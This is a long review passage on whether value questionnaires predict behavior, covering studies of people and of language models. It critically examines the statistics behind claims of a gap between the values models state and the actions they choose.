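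Whether values or traits predict better may also depend on how much thought or feeling is involved. For example, a person's values may influence their decision to go to church more than how cheerful they feel. In *The Big Five personality factors and personal values* (2002), Roccas, Sagiv and others found that traits and values correlated differently with religiosity among 246 students. Parks-Leduc and colleagues report that, in that research, values better predicted an outcome based on thinking, while traits better predicted one based on emotion.

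### Values in people's own words

A questionnaire can only measure the values its author thought to include. Someone whose main aim is to be a good mother will not find it among the SVS items. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, therefore asked 767 people on Amazon's crowdworking site to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people also wrote for six minutes about everything they had done in the past week and completed the SVS, with the tasks in random order.

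Boyd and colleagues then left out rare words and grammatical ones such as "the", and used software to find which of the remaining words tended to appear together. They grouped these words into 16 themes in the essays on values, such as religion, honesty and family, and 27 in the essays on behavior, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of words in their essay that belonged to that theme.

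The SVS was related to 6 of the 27 behavior themes, while the written values were related to 14. But Boyd and colleagues counted even weak relations, down to 1 percent of the variance explained (a correlation of .10). At that correlation, someone in the upper half on a value has only a 53 percent chance of being in the upper half on the behavior.

The written values also had more chances to be related to behavior, because there were 16 of them and only ten SVS values. Boyd and colleagues' results show about 15 relations among the 270 possible pairs of an SVS value and a behavior theme, and about 24 among the 432 pairs for the written values, which is about 6 percent in both cases. The SVS relations were concentrated on fewer behaviors, as Schwartz's theory predicts, since an act that expresses one value should also be related to neighboring and opposing values. The written values were therefore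 related to more kinds of behavior, but a typical written value was no more likely than an SVS value to be related to a given behavior.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure what matters to someone. Boyd and colleagues describe a participant whose SVS scores they consider uninformative. But the centered score for power was −1.72, which suggests that power mattered very little to this person. An essay is unlikely to reveal that, because few people write about what they don't care about. The participant's essay scored 4.76 percent on the work theme, more than four times the average.

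But the whole essay has only 84 words, so that score comes from four of them. They appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", which is on the theme's word list. The participant wrote about trying "my best" to stay positive and hoping "for the best", and neither phrase is about work. Such errors would normally weaken the correlations with behavior, so a better analysis of the same essays might predict behavior better.

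### Better measurement, or the same subject twice?

The correlations could also be too high because the values essays describe people's circumstances as well as their values. "Child" is a typical word in both the family theme from the values essays and the family care theme from the behavior essays. A mother of three is likely to use it in both, while a woman without children may use it less even if she cares about family just as much. The mother's benevolence score on the SVS doesn't show whether she has children, so it can't predict as well how often she mentions them.

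In their second study, Boyd and colleagues analyzed the Facebook posts of 130,828 people who had each written at least 200 words. They used the value themes from the essays and a new set of behavior themes from the posts, and removed any word that appeared in both sets from the behavior themes. The written values were still related to many more behavior themes than scores on the SVS were. Of the users, 1,260 had completed the SVS.

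Even with shared words removed, the value and behavior themes can still cover the same subjects. The religious value theme includes "God" and "church", while the religious behavior theme includes "worship" and "pray", and someone who posts about a church service may use all four. In the first study, people wrote separate essays about their values and their behavior, but here both scores came from the same posts. Some of the "behaviors" were topics rather than behaviors, such as severe weather and celebrities.

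In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues say it is unsurprising that themes drawn from a set of texts explain more of the variation in those texts than Schwartz's values do. They add that such themes may not apply to other texts. Boyd and colleagues showed that their value themes were related to what people discussed on Facebook, so the themes have some use outside the essays. But neither study tested the themes against a record of what people did.

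Such a test could use the same essays on values and measure behavior through reports from participants' partners, or through records of donations or attendance at events. Researchers would also need to compare people in similar circumstances, such as parents with other parents. If the essays still predicted behavior better than the SVS did, better measurement would be a convincing explanation.

### Inferring Schwartz's values from text

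Ponizovskiy and colleagues instead started from Schwartz's ten values. They compiled a dictionary of 1,068 words, each assigned to one value, and developed and tested it on texts by more than 180,000 people. Both "danger" and "safe" count toward security, since someone who cares about safety should use both words more often.

For seven of the ten values, the dictionary scores correlated at about .1 to .4 with people's own ratings. If the dictionary is another measure of values, it agrees poorly with the questionnaires. But Ponizovskiy and colleagues regard writing as a behavior that can express values, and correlations of this size are typical between values and behavior.

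The scores were also not very stable. For bloggers who posted in two successive years, the centered scores correlated .32 on average between years, with typical posts about eight months apart. Vecchione's questionnaire scores correlated above .70, though over only about 100 days. What people write depends on recent events in their lives as well as on their general values.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues also review attempts to predict questionnaire scores from social media posts. In one study, the language of 799 Reddit users explained 14 to 18 percent of the variance in their PVQ scores. Researchers might be able to use this method to estimate values when they can't give people a questionnaire. But if a program is designed only to reproduce PVQ scores, doing so accurately isn't evidence that it predicts behavior better than the PVQ.

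### Inferring values from purchases

Shopping records show what people did without relying on their memory or honesty. *Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 5,440 purchases from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Each purchase came with a record of the customer's actions in the same product category over the preceding day, such as searching, reading reviews and checking coupons, with an average of 341 actions per purchase.

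A language model summarized the actions and compared them with descriptions of 28 consumer values, including price sensitivity, trust in brands and concern about risk. Human reviewers then corrected the labels. In a sample of 1,000 purchases, the model chose the same main value as a panel of three psychology experts 87 percent of the time. Hou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to judge whether there was enough evidence for each value, and it outperformed several larger models.

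Agreement with experts shows that the model interprets behavior as they do, but both could be wrong about the customer's motives. Hou and colleagues note that reading reviews doesn't always mean that a customer is averse to risk. She might read them because she enjoys comparing cameras, or because she is buying one for a friend and doesn't know what he needs.

Inferring values from behavior also risks circular reasoning. If we call a customer cautious because she read forty reviews, we can't then use her caution to explain why she read them. The inferred value has to predict something else, such as whether she buys insurance for a trip six months later. Researchers could also give customers the PVQ and see whether their answers or the inferred values better predict their later purchases.

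Even accurate labels may describe something narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense. A customer's concern about risk when buying a child's car seat may be a value state, and she may still buy the cheapest umbrella without reading any reviews. Researchers would have to follow her through many different purchases to tell whether she generally puts security first.

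## Language models' stated values compared with the actions they choose

A language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now ask chatbots whether to change jobs or how to deal with a difficult sister, so a model that favored achievement or tradition could push many people the same way. A value questionnaire such as the PVQ looks like a convenient check because a model can complete it in seconds, and researchers can compare its answers with those of people in dozens of countries.

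The check is useful only if the answers reveal something about what the model will recommend or do. This is harder to test in models than in people, because a model has no past year of everyday behavior to report. Yehudai and colleagues gave models the EBQ as well as the PVQ, which suited their aim of simulating human respondents. But a model has no neighbors, so when it answers a question about how often it lends things to them, it isn't reporting its own behavior. Most researchers instead have the model choose between actions, then compare its choices with the values it endorses.

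### Stating a stance, then picking an action

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced ValueActionLens, a test that compares the values language models state with the actions they choose. It uses 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as social power, loyalty and choosing one's own goals. For every combination of these values with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, a language model wrote one action that fits the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Twenty-seven people with the relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88 percent of them correct.

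The test has two independent parts. In the first, Shen and colleagues asked the model how far it agrees with a value in a given setting, such as social power in matters of health in Nigeria. They asked in eight ways, some worded like the SVS and some like the PVQ, and averaged the answers. In the second, they showed the model the two actions for that value and setting and had it pick one. A mismatch occurs when the model's answers support the value but its chosen action goes against it, or when its answers oppose the value but its action fits it.

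The table shows the results for 7,392 pairs of actions per model. The last column is the F1 score, the study's main measure of agreement, averaged over the 12 countries.

| Model | Released | Endorsed the value, picked against it | Rejected the value, picked for it | All mismatches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% | .18 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% | .49 |
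| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 497 | 695 | 16.1% | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% | .56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 802 | 284 | 14.7% | .44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | January 2025 | 789 | 413 | 16.3% | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% | .41 |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. How Shen and colleagues measured agreement still matters, because their conclusion that stated values align poorly with actions depends on it.

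### How 15 percent of mismatches becomes an F1 of .56

GPT-4o-mini's stance and its choice matched in 84.5 percent of cases. Its F1 was lower, at .56, because F1 leaves out most of the matches, so that score does not mean the model contradicted itself almost half the time.

Researchers designed F1 for finding rare things, such as a disease, where it would be too easy to score well by always answering "no". They have to decide which answer counts as the thing to be found, and Shen and colleagues chose rejection of a value. The formula is then

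F1 = 2 × joint rejections / (2 × joint rejections + mismatches),

where a joint rejection means that the model rejects the value and also picks the action against it. Cases in which it endorses the value and picks the fitting action don't appear in the formula at all.

GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches and an F1 of .564, which implies about 740 joint rejections, since 1,480 / (1,480 + 1,144) = .564. Subtracting the mismatches and joint rejections from the total gives the number of remaining cases.

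| | Picked the action for the value | Picked the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the value | About 5,508 | 415 |
| Rejected the value | 729 | About 740 |

If Shen and colleagues had calculated F1 for endorsements instead, the same answers would have scored .91. Both scores are correct, but neither is a good summary on its own, and the table is more informative. GPT-4o-mini picked the fitting action 93 percent of the time when it endorsed a value, but picked the opposing action only about half the time when it rejected one.

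The match between GPT-4o-mini's stated values and its choices is still far from random. If we kept the number of rejections the same but shuffled the choices, we would expect mismatches in 29 percent of cases and an F1 of about .17. Knowing that GPT-4o-mini had rejected a value raised the chance of it picking the opposing action from 7 to 50 percent, so its stated values helped predict its choices within this test.

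F1 can also change which model looks most consistent. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches of the seven models but a lower F1 than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5-turbo scored worst by far, mainly because it picked the action against a value only about 190 times in 7,392. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. GPT-4o-mini scored .67 for the United States and .47 for the Philippines, a gap that may partly reflect how many values it rejected for each country.

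Some of the mismatches are hardly contradictions. In one example, a model rejected social power as a value for work in India but chose to delegate tasks and make sure the team met its deadlines. "Social power" sounds like domination, but the action sounds like ordinary management. In another, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life but chose to criticize fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them. The alternative was to give the group unwavering support, and a person can value loyalty without doing that. People also disagree about which actions are examples of a value, and here the examples were determined by the language model that wrote the actions.

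Shen and colleagues see the mismatches as a possible warning of harm. One of the researchers read about 7,100 mismatched cases and sorted the risky ones by type, and discrimination was the most common. The counts add up to 480, so most of the mismatches apparently posed no clear risk.

### The PVQ and dilemmas from Reddit

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic situations and gave the same test to people. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, divided equally among work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers arranged these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for a total of 15,000 questions in their dataset, VALACT-15K.

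In one request, a separated mother objects that her three-year-old son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. She says she and the father had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

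Huang and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ and the questions to ten models released between May 2024 and July 2025, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who paid enough attention. Each person completed the PVQ and then answered about 110 of the questions.

The researchers calculated two profiles of ten numbers for every person and model. One contains the centered PVQ scores, and the other shows how often the person or model chose the action for each value. They then averaged the profiles within each group and compared them.

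| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' PVQ answers and models' choices | .32 |
| People's PVQ answers and people's choices | .41 |
| Models' PVQ answers and people's PVQ answers | .91 |
| Models' choices and people's choices | .99 |

These are profile correlations over ten values, so they aren't comparable with the .34 from the four-country study, which is a value–behavior correlation. The .41 means only that, averaged across the 47 people, the values rated highest were not reliably the ones chosen most often.

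A correlation over ten points has to reach about .63 to be statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between questionnaire answers and choices runs from about −.39 to .79 for the models and from −.30 to .83 for the people. The data are therefore compatible with strong agreement or with none, and they can't show that people are more consistent than models. Huang and colleagues describe a "systematic knowledge-action gap" in both groups, but two correlations this imprecise can't establish one.

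The .99 is far more precise and suggests a reason for the low correlations. The models' choices resembled people's choices much more closely than they resembled the models' own PVQ answers. Some options may be better advice whatever one's values are. Proposing a meeting is a sensible reply to the mother, whereas a lecture on family traditions would help few people, including those who care about tradition. If actions written to express tradition are often poor advice, both people and models will avoid them, and their choices will reflect the quality of the options more than anyone's priorities. A better test would first have other people rate how sensible each option is, then offer only options with similar ratings.

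The gap between the models' stated values and their chosen actions probably doesn't come from a failure to recognize which option expresses which value. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues named a value and told four of the models to pick the action that best matched it, and they succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, but it might be good role-play, since an ambitious person doesn't choose the most ambitious action in every situation, such as a family quarrel.

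### Why a questionnaire can't predict differences that barely exist

For every pair of the ten models, the profiles of choices correlated between .99 and 1.00, so there are almost no differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. For example, if the models picked the benevolent action in 15.8 to 16.2 percent of all questions, guessing 16 percent for every model would be off by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even if the PVQ ranked the models perfectly, it could not improve on that guess by more than this.

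The models' PVQ profiles were also similar, correlating above .85 for every pair except those involving Gemini, which averaged .70 with the others. Pairing one model's PVQ answers with another model's choices would hardly change the correlation, so we would have learned little about any particular model even if its answers and choices had correlated highly.

People varied far more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −.79 to .98. Part of this difference comes from the study's design. Each value appeared in only about 43 of the questions a person answered, so chance alone would typically shift how often the person picked it by about 7 percentage points. For a model that answered all 15,000 questions, each value appeared about 6,000 times, which reduces the chance error to about half a point. People were also less consistent than this calculation assumes, giving the same answer 69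 percent of the time when a question came up twice. A fairer comparison would give each model a random set of 107 questions and check how similar the profiles still are.

Two models with nearly identical totals may also make different choices. Both may pick the benevolent action in 16 percent of questions, but for different people asking for advice. The totals therefore don't show what either model would advise the mother with the three-year-old, which is the only choice that matters to her.

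Newer research with many more models also finds strong similarities. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each and placed the answers in the same ten-value space as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The leading commercial models clustered tightly, outside the region of people's answers, while models with freely available weights were somewhat more scattered. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less varied answers than the population of any country. The clustering is more relevant to how similar models are, because the comparison with countries is between one model's repeated answers and the answers of many different people, and doesn't measure how much models differ from each other.

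If models hardly differ from one another, researchers could still test whether the same model chooses differently when a dilemma concerns money instead of family, and whether its answers to a questionnaire about each topic predict the change. But this would show whether the model is sensitive to context, not whether it has stable priorities.

### Values inferred from choices

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) infer a model's values from its choices. Their method, LitmusValues, uses 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, another AI has exaggerated the success of a new treatment, but reporting this would stop trials that are helping terminal patients. The test covers 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care. Instead of using Schwartz's values, Chiu and colleagues drew all 16 from documents in which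 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave.

They treat each choice as a match between the values behind the two actions. If the model reports the exaggeration, truthfulness beats protection. They then calculate an Elo rating for each value. Elo ratings are used to rank chess players, and beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, a value rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their matches. Unlike a plain count of choices, the ratings take some account of the strength of each value's opponents.

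Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked, but first by their choices. Across all 16 values, the stated and chosen rankings correlated −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. The stated rankings were therefore a poor guide to these choices. But with only 16 values, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so the results don't show that the models reverse their stated priorities.

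Models differed clearly on the dilemmas, unlike on VALACT-15K. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, a student's essay hints at trouble at home, but the AI has been told to grade only the writing. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, and the other two did not. Models may therefore have differed so little in the Reddit study because many of its questions probably had one obviously sensible answer.

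Because the models differed, Chiu and colleagues could ask whether a model's values predict risky behavior. In the dilemmas, actions associated with truthfulness were 78 percent less likely than other actions to involve seeking power. Actions associated with care were about twice as likely as others to violate someone's privacy. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled both the values and the risks of each action. An action that involves lying is unlikely to be labeled "truthfulness", so some of these associations follow from what the labels mean.

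They also ran a better test, using risks that another group had measured separately. HarmBench uses automated attacks to try to get models to help with cybercrime, misinformation and other harm, and a higher score means a model resists better. The table shows how the Elo ratings of six values correlated with HarmBench scores across 28 models.

| Value | Correlation with resisting harmful requests |
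|---|---|
| Privacy | .51 |
| Truthfulness | .43 |
| Respect | .40 |
| Care | −.48 |
| Learning | −.49 |
| Sustainability | −.55 |

These correlations between values and behavior are calculated across models instead of people, and they are the closest parallel here to the human studies. They are fairly high. Six of the 16 values are significant, while chance alone would make about one significant.

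However, the 28 models weren't independent, because several came from the same developer and related models tend to resemble each other. A company that trains its models hard to refuse dangerous requests may also train them to protect personal data, and privacy would then predict refusals without causing them. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an early warning, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to make a model safer by changing how much weight it gives to privacy. Comparing versions of one model that differ only in how much weight they were trained to give privacy would help show whether that weight affects refusals.

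### Asking about the option itself

Models' answers can predict their choices better when the questions are closer to the choice. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had models rate possible actions one at a time and later choose between them. It tested 35 versions of models with freely available weights on 5,144 situations, including dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues. Each pair of actions was presented in both orders because models often favor an option for its position. Every model with enough usable data showed such a bias, some toward the first option and some toward the second.

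Only 17 of the 35 models gave enough usable answers to compare their ratings with their choices. In all 17, the higher-rated option was more likely to be chosen, typically about 73 percent of the time when ties count as half. The relation met all of the researchers' statistical requirements in ten models.

When a question names a specific action, a model's answer predicts its later choice fairly well, so models aren't simply inconsistent. An abstract questionnaire adds a step, because the model has to connect "caring for others" with a particular reply to a particular person. People face the same step. Someone's answer when asked if she would lend her neighbor a bicycle probably predicts the loan better than her benevolence score does. But that answer predicts only the loan, whereas a value score might predict many acts.

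The quality of the tests is another obstacle. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 ways of measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models and found that only three came with statistics on how repeatable the results were. Without these, we can't tell whether a low correlation reflects a real gap between stated values and actions or random error. The paper also cites research by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values correlated below .3 with their behavior in a donation task.

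### From written dilemmas to agents

A model that selects "report the falsified results" in a written dilemma hasn't reported anything. It chose from a short list of ready-made actions and didn't have to notice the falsification among hundreds of files. In people, we would call such an answer a hypothetical intention, and people's intentions often match their values better than their later acts do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) criticizes multiple-choice tests for similar reasons and instead examines the advice that models write.

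A model can also work as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 394 simulated settings with working tools and data, and wrote 4,335 tasks that bring two values into conflict without naming them. The values come from 28 psychological questionnaires and theories, including the PVQ. For each task, psychologists checked two sample solutions, one favoring each value. Another language model used a scoring guide to judge how far the agent's steps served each value.

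Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. On Schwartz's ten values, the agents' actions scored highest for security (6.9 on a scale up to 10), self-direction (6.8) and universalism (6.5), and lowest for benevolence (5.2), stimulation and hedonism (both 5.0). In the Reddit study, the models had ranked benevolence among the top three values in their PVQ answers and given little priority to security. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is indirect. The tasks may also explain the difference, because an agent organizing a company's records has many chances to protect data but few to look after a friend.

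In a more direct test, Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The models' ranking of values differed markedly between the two formats. This undermines the use of written dilemmas, as well as questionnaires, in place of observing what an agent does.

Dong and colleagues emphasize how similar the agents were, but their evidence is weaker than the near-perfect correlations in the Reddit study. They cite the narrow range of the models' average scores over all values, from 5.2 to 6.2 for the PVQ values. Two agents can have the same average and opposite priorities, though. Security was among the top three values for ten of the 14 models, which suggests a common pattern, but hedonism ranked first for one small model, Qwen3 30B. On purity, a moral concern from another questionnaire, Grok 4.20 scored 3.3 and Gemini 3 Flash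 8.4. These differences leave more variation for a questionnaire to predict than there was in VALACT-15K.

An agent's behavior also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and standing instructions and controls its input at each step. Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four harnesses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh of ten values in a minimal harness and second in OpenClaw, a popular one. A model's score for a single value varied by more than one point between harnesses in about three-quarters of 93 comparisons.

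Dong and colleagues consider this variation comparable to the differences between model families. That probably exaggerates the effect of the harness, because they compare variation in single values with variation in averages over many values, and averages vary less. But even a smaller effect would be a problem for a questionnaire given to the model without a harness, since the same answers would have to predict several different patterns of behavior.

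Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, told web-browsing agents which values to follow. The instructions changed the agents' decisions, but whatever stood out on the page still had a strong influence. For example, an agent told to put the environment first might still buy the product with the largest banner.

To find out whether a questionnaire predicts what agents do, researchers would have to give it to many complete systems, each with its own model, harness and instructions, and record how each handles the same long tasks. They could then correlate values with behavior across systems, as Schwartz and colleagues did across people. The correlation would be informative only if the systems differed enough in their behavior and some of the tasks involved choices that benevolence or tradition could affect.

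## Language models' value questionnaires compared with their answers to users

A value questionnaire for language models would be most useful if it predicted their replies to users, since those replies are what most users see. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether one does, using eight models with freely available weights. They gave each model the PVQ, then calculated how likely it was to answer real questions with replies that other researchers had already linked to Schwartz's values.

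The questionnaires and the replies gave quite different value profiles. But the replies measure behavior less directly than they may seem to, and how Song and colleagues scored them matters.

### Linking replies to values

The questions and replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 questions with five possible replies to each. People asked chatbots some of these questions and sent others to Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. Value Portrait includes a Reddit post only if readers disagreed about it, so these dilemmas are less likely than those in VALACT-15K to have one obviously sensible answer.

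GPT-4o wrote the replies without aiming at any particular value. According to Didenko and colleagues, the creators had first tried to get replies that expressed chosen values, but this worked only about 11 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about VALACT-15K, because language models wrote its options to express chosen values.

The creators then used people's ratings to determine which values each reply expressed. The 681 participants completed the 21-item PVQ, and about 46 of them rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thinking. For example, a reply counted as expressing power if people who valued power more also rated the reply as more similar to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least .30. This produced 286 links between a reply and a value.

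Some of these links are probably coincidences. There were 5,200 possible pairs of a reply and a value. In a sample of 46 people, an unrelated pair has about a 2 percent chance of correlating at .30 or more, so chance alone would produce about 110 links.

### From probabilities to a value profile

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can therefore take a reply that someone else wrote and calculate how likely the model was to write it. Song and colleagues turned these probabilities into a value profile in four steps:

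1. They calculated the probability of each reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a reply had three tokens with probabilities of .5, .2 and .4, its probability would be .04. Whole replies have extremely small probabilities, so the researchers used logarithms, which are easier to handle. The logarithm of .04 is −3.2, and scores closer to zero mean likelier replies.
2. For each question, they averaged the scores of the replies linked to a given value.
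3. They averaged the results over all the questions that had such a reply.
4. They ranked the ten values by score and compared this ranking with the model's ranking on the PVQ.

Suppose one question has two replies linked to benevolence, with scores of −150 and −170, and another question has one, with a score of −200. The averages for the two questions are −160 and −200, and the average of those, −180, is the score for benevolence. If power scores −190, benevolence ranks above it.

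| Rankings compared | Average correlation across eight models |
|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ and 21-item PVQ | .74 |
| 40-item PVQ and replies | .31 |
| 21-item PVQ and replies | .28 |

These are profile correlations, and the .31 is almost the same as the .32 that Huang and colleagues found between models' PVQ answers and their choices. The .74 is a high standard of comparison, because the shorter PVQ derives from the longer one and many of the questions are nearly the same. Still, in all eight models, the two questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies. The correlation between the 40-item PVQ and the replies ranged from −.08 for Qwen3 30B to .72 for Qwen2.5 72B.

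### What the reply scores leave uncertain

Longer replies get lower scores, whatever values they express. A reply of 100 tokens that each have a probability of .25 scores −139, while a reply of 120 such tokens scores −166. That difference is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the ten values for Qwen3 235B. If the replies linked to benevolence are short, benevolence will rank high for every model.

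Song and colleagues checked whether the length of the replies affected the result by dividing each reply's score by its number of tokens. Agreement with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) then fell from .31 to −.04 for the 40-item version and from .28 to −.16 for the 21-item version. Their conclusion that questionnaires and replies disagree holds either way, but the weak positive relation before this adjustment may have come from the length of the replies.

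The values are also scored on different sets of questions. Replies linked to power appear under 45 questions, and replies linked to self-direction under nine. If those nine questions happen to invite predictable answers, self-direction will score high even in a model that never prefers the self-directed reply to the other four. Subtracting the average score of a question's five replies from the score of each reply would remove this problem.

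The reply profiles also seem to contain a lot of noise. If a model consistently favored some values, replies linked to the same value should have had similar scores, but they were no more alike than replies grouped at random. The order of the ten values in the replies could therefore be largely accidental, in which case it would be unlikely to agree closely with any questionnaire. The two models whose reply scores differed most by value, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B, also agreed best with their own PVQ answers (.72 and .52), but eight models are too few to establish a pattern.

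The dataset does contain some signal, however. When Song and colleagues scored the same replies by how much people identified with them, replies linked to the same value got similar scores. People also identified more with replies that matched their own values, as measured by the PVQ. To avoid circularity, Song and colleagues worked out the links between replies and values from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The correlation was only .06, but it is for single ratings of single replies, and a total over many replies would correlate more strongly.

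So people's PVQ scores do give some indication of which replies they will agree with. This doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the .06 comes from comparing people with one another and the .31 from comparing values within a model. The participants also judged replies they were shown rather than writing their own.

The most important limit is that the replies were also fixed rather than freely written by the models. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every question and ranked them by probability together with the five fixed ones. If the fixed replies were typical of what the models write, the best of the five would rank between second and third on average, but its average rank was 5.7. For both Gemma models, it typically ranked 11th, below all ten of the model's own replies. The Gemma scores therefore show only which of five unlikely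 replies is the least unlikely. Gemma might usually ask the user a question first, for example, and the scores would not reveal that.

### Whether models recognize what a question measures

Song and colleagues think the wording of the PVQ explains much of the disagreement. An item such as "It is important to them to be rich" is obviously about power. A model that recognizes a question about power or benevolence can give the answer its training favors, even if that value has little influence on the advice it writes.

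Seven of the models judged whether each item measured each value. Their average F1 was .69 for the 40-item PVQ. For the Value Portrait replies it was .09, no better than answering "yes" every time.

The effects of training fit this explanation. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. After training, the models rated benevolence and universalism about one point higher on the PVQ's six-point scale. But replies linked to these values and to agreeableness, a similar personality trait, became more likely in only seven comparisons and less likely in five.

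In a more direct test, Song and colleagues disguised the questions by rewriting all 40 PVQ items as descriptions of concrete behavior. For instance, the person who tries hard not to get sick became someone who books every check-up and keeps sanitizer in the car. The table shows the average changes across the eight models.

| | Original items | Reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| Success in recognizing the value (F1) | .70 | .63 |
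| Variance in answers explained by which value the item measures | 53% | 43% |
| Agreement with the replies | .31 | .42 |

By chance alone, the value an item measures would explain about 23 percent of the variance. The answers became less consistent and agreed better with the replies, as the recognition account predicts. But consistency fell in only five of the eight models, and the drop was not significant (p = .078). When Song and colleagues reworded a Big Five questionnaire in the same way, consistency fell by half, and it fell in every model. The evidence that recognition shapes the answers is therefore stronger for personality traits than for values.

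The models also still recognized most of the values after the rewording. Their rankings on the original and reworded items correlated .72, about as highly as their rankings on the two versions of the PVQ, so the rewording changed the value profile no more than switching to a shorter questionnaire did.

The reworded items also ask about acts instead of goals. Someone may care a great deal about health and never carry sanitizer, so we expect people's answers to become less consistent too. Giving people the reworded items would show how much of the drop in consistency is unrelated to recognition.

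### Asking models about their own habits

Language models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) may not match their answers to users because the PVQ was written for humans. It asks about wealth, adventure and staying healthy, but a model has no money or body. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things models do. Models rate statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

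Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers fell into five groups:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgment
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** being original and opinionated
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, introductions and offers that nobody asked for

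These are habits, which are closer to personality traits than to values, so self-reports should predict behavior more easily here than in most research on values.

To see how the models behave, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. Three language models rated the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Habit | Self-reports and people's ratings | AI ratings and people's ratings |
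|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The average of .09 has a 95 percent confidence interval of −.07 to .18, which rules out even a moderate relation overall. In the four-country study, people's ratings of their own behavior correlated .43 with their partners' ratings. But partners have years to observe each other, while each language model's score depended on a median of 37 ratings.

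Those scores contained so much random error that the correlations would have reached only about .55 to .78 even if the models had described themselves perfectly. But random error can't explain the result for guardedness. People's ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other habit and agreed well with the AI ratings, yet the models' self-reports had a slightly negative correlation with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded than average.

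Verbosity is a partial exception. With only 25 models, its correlation of .40 has a confidence interval from −.18 to .70, so the true relation could be strong or absent. The self-reports also correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. If the self-reports do reflect verbosity, they seem to reflect the unrequested extras more than the length.

Replacing the human questions didn't close the gap, possibly because Contreras asked each question in a new conversation, where a model had no record of its earlier replies. A person judging whether she talks too much, by contrast, can remember how much she talked at dinner last night.

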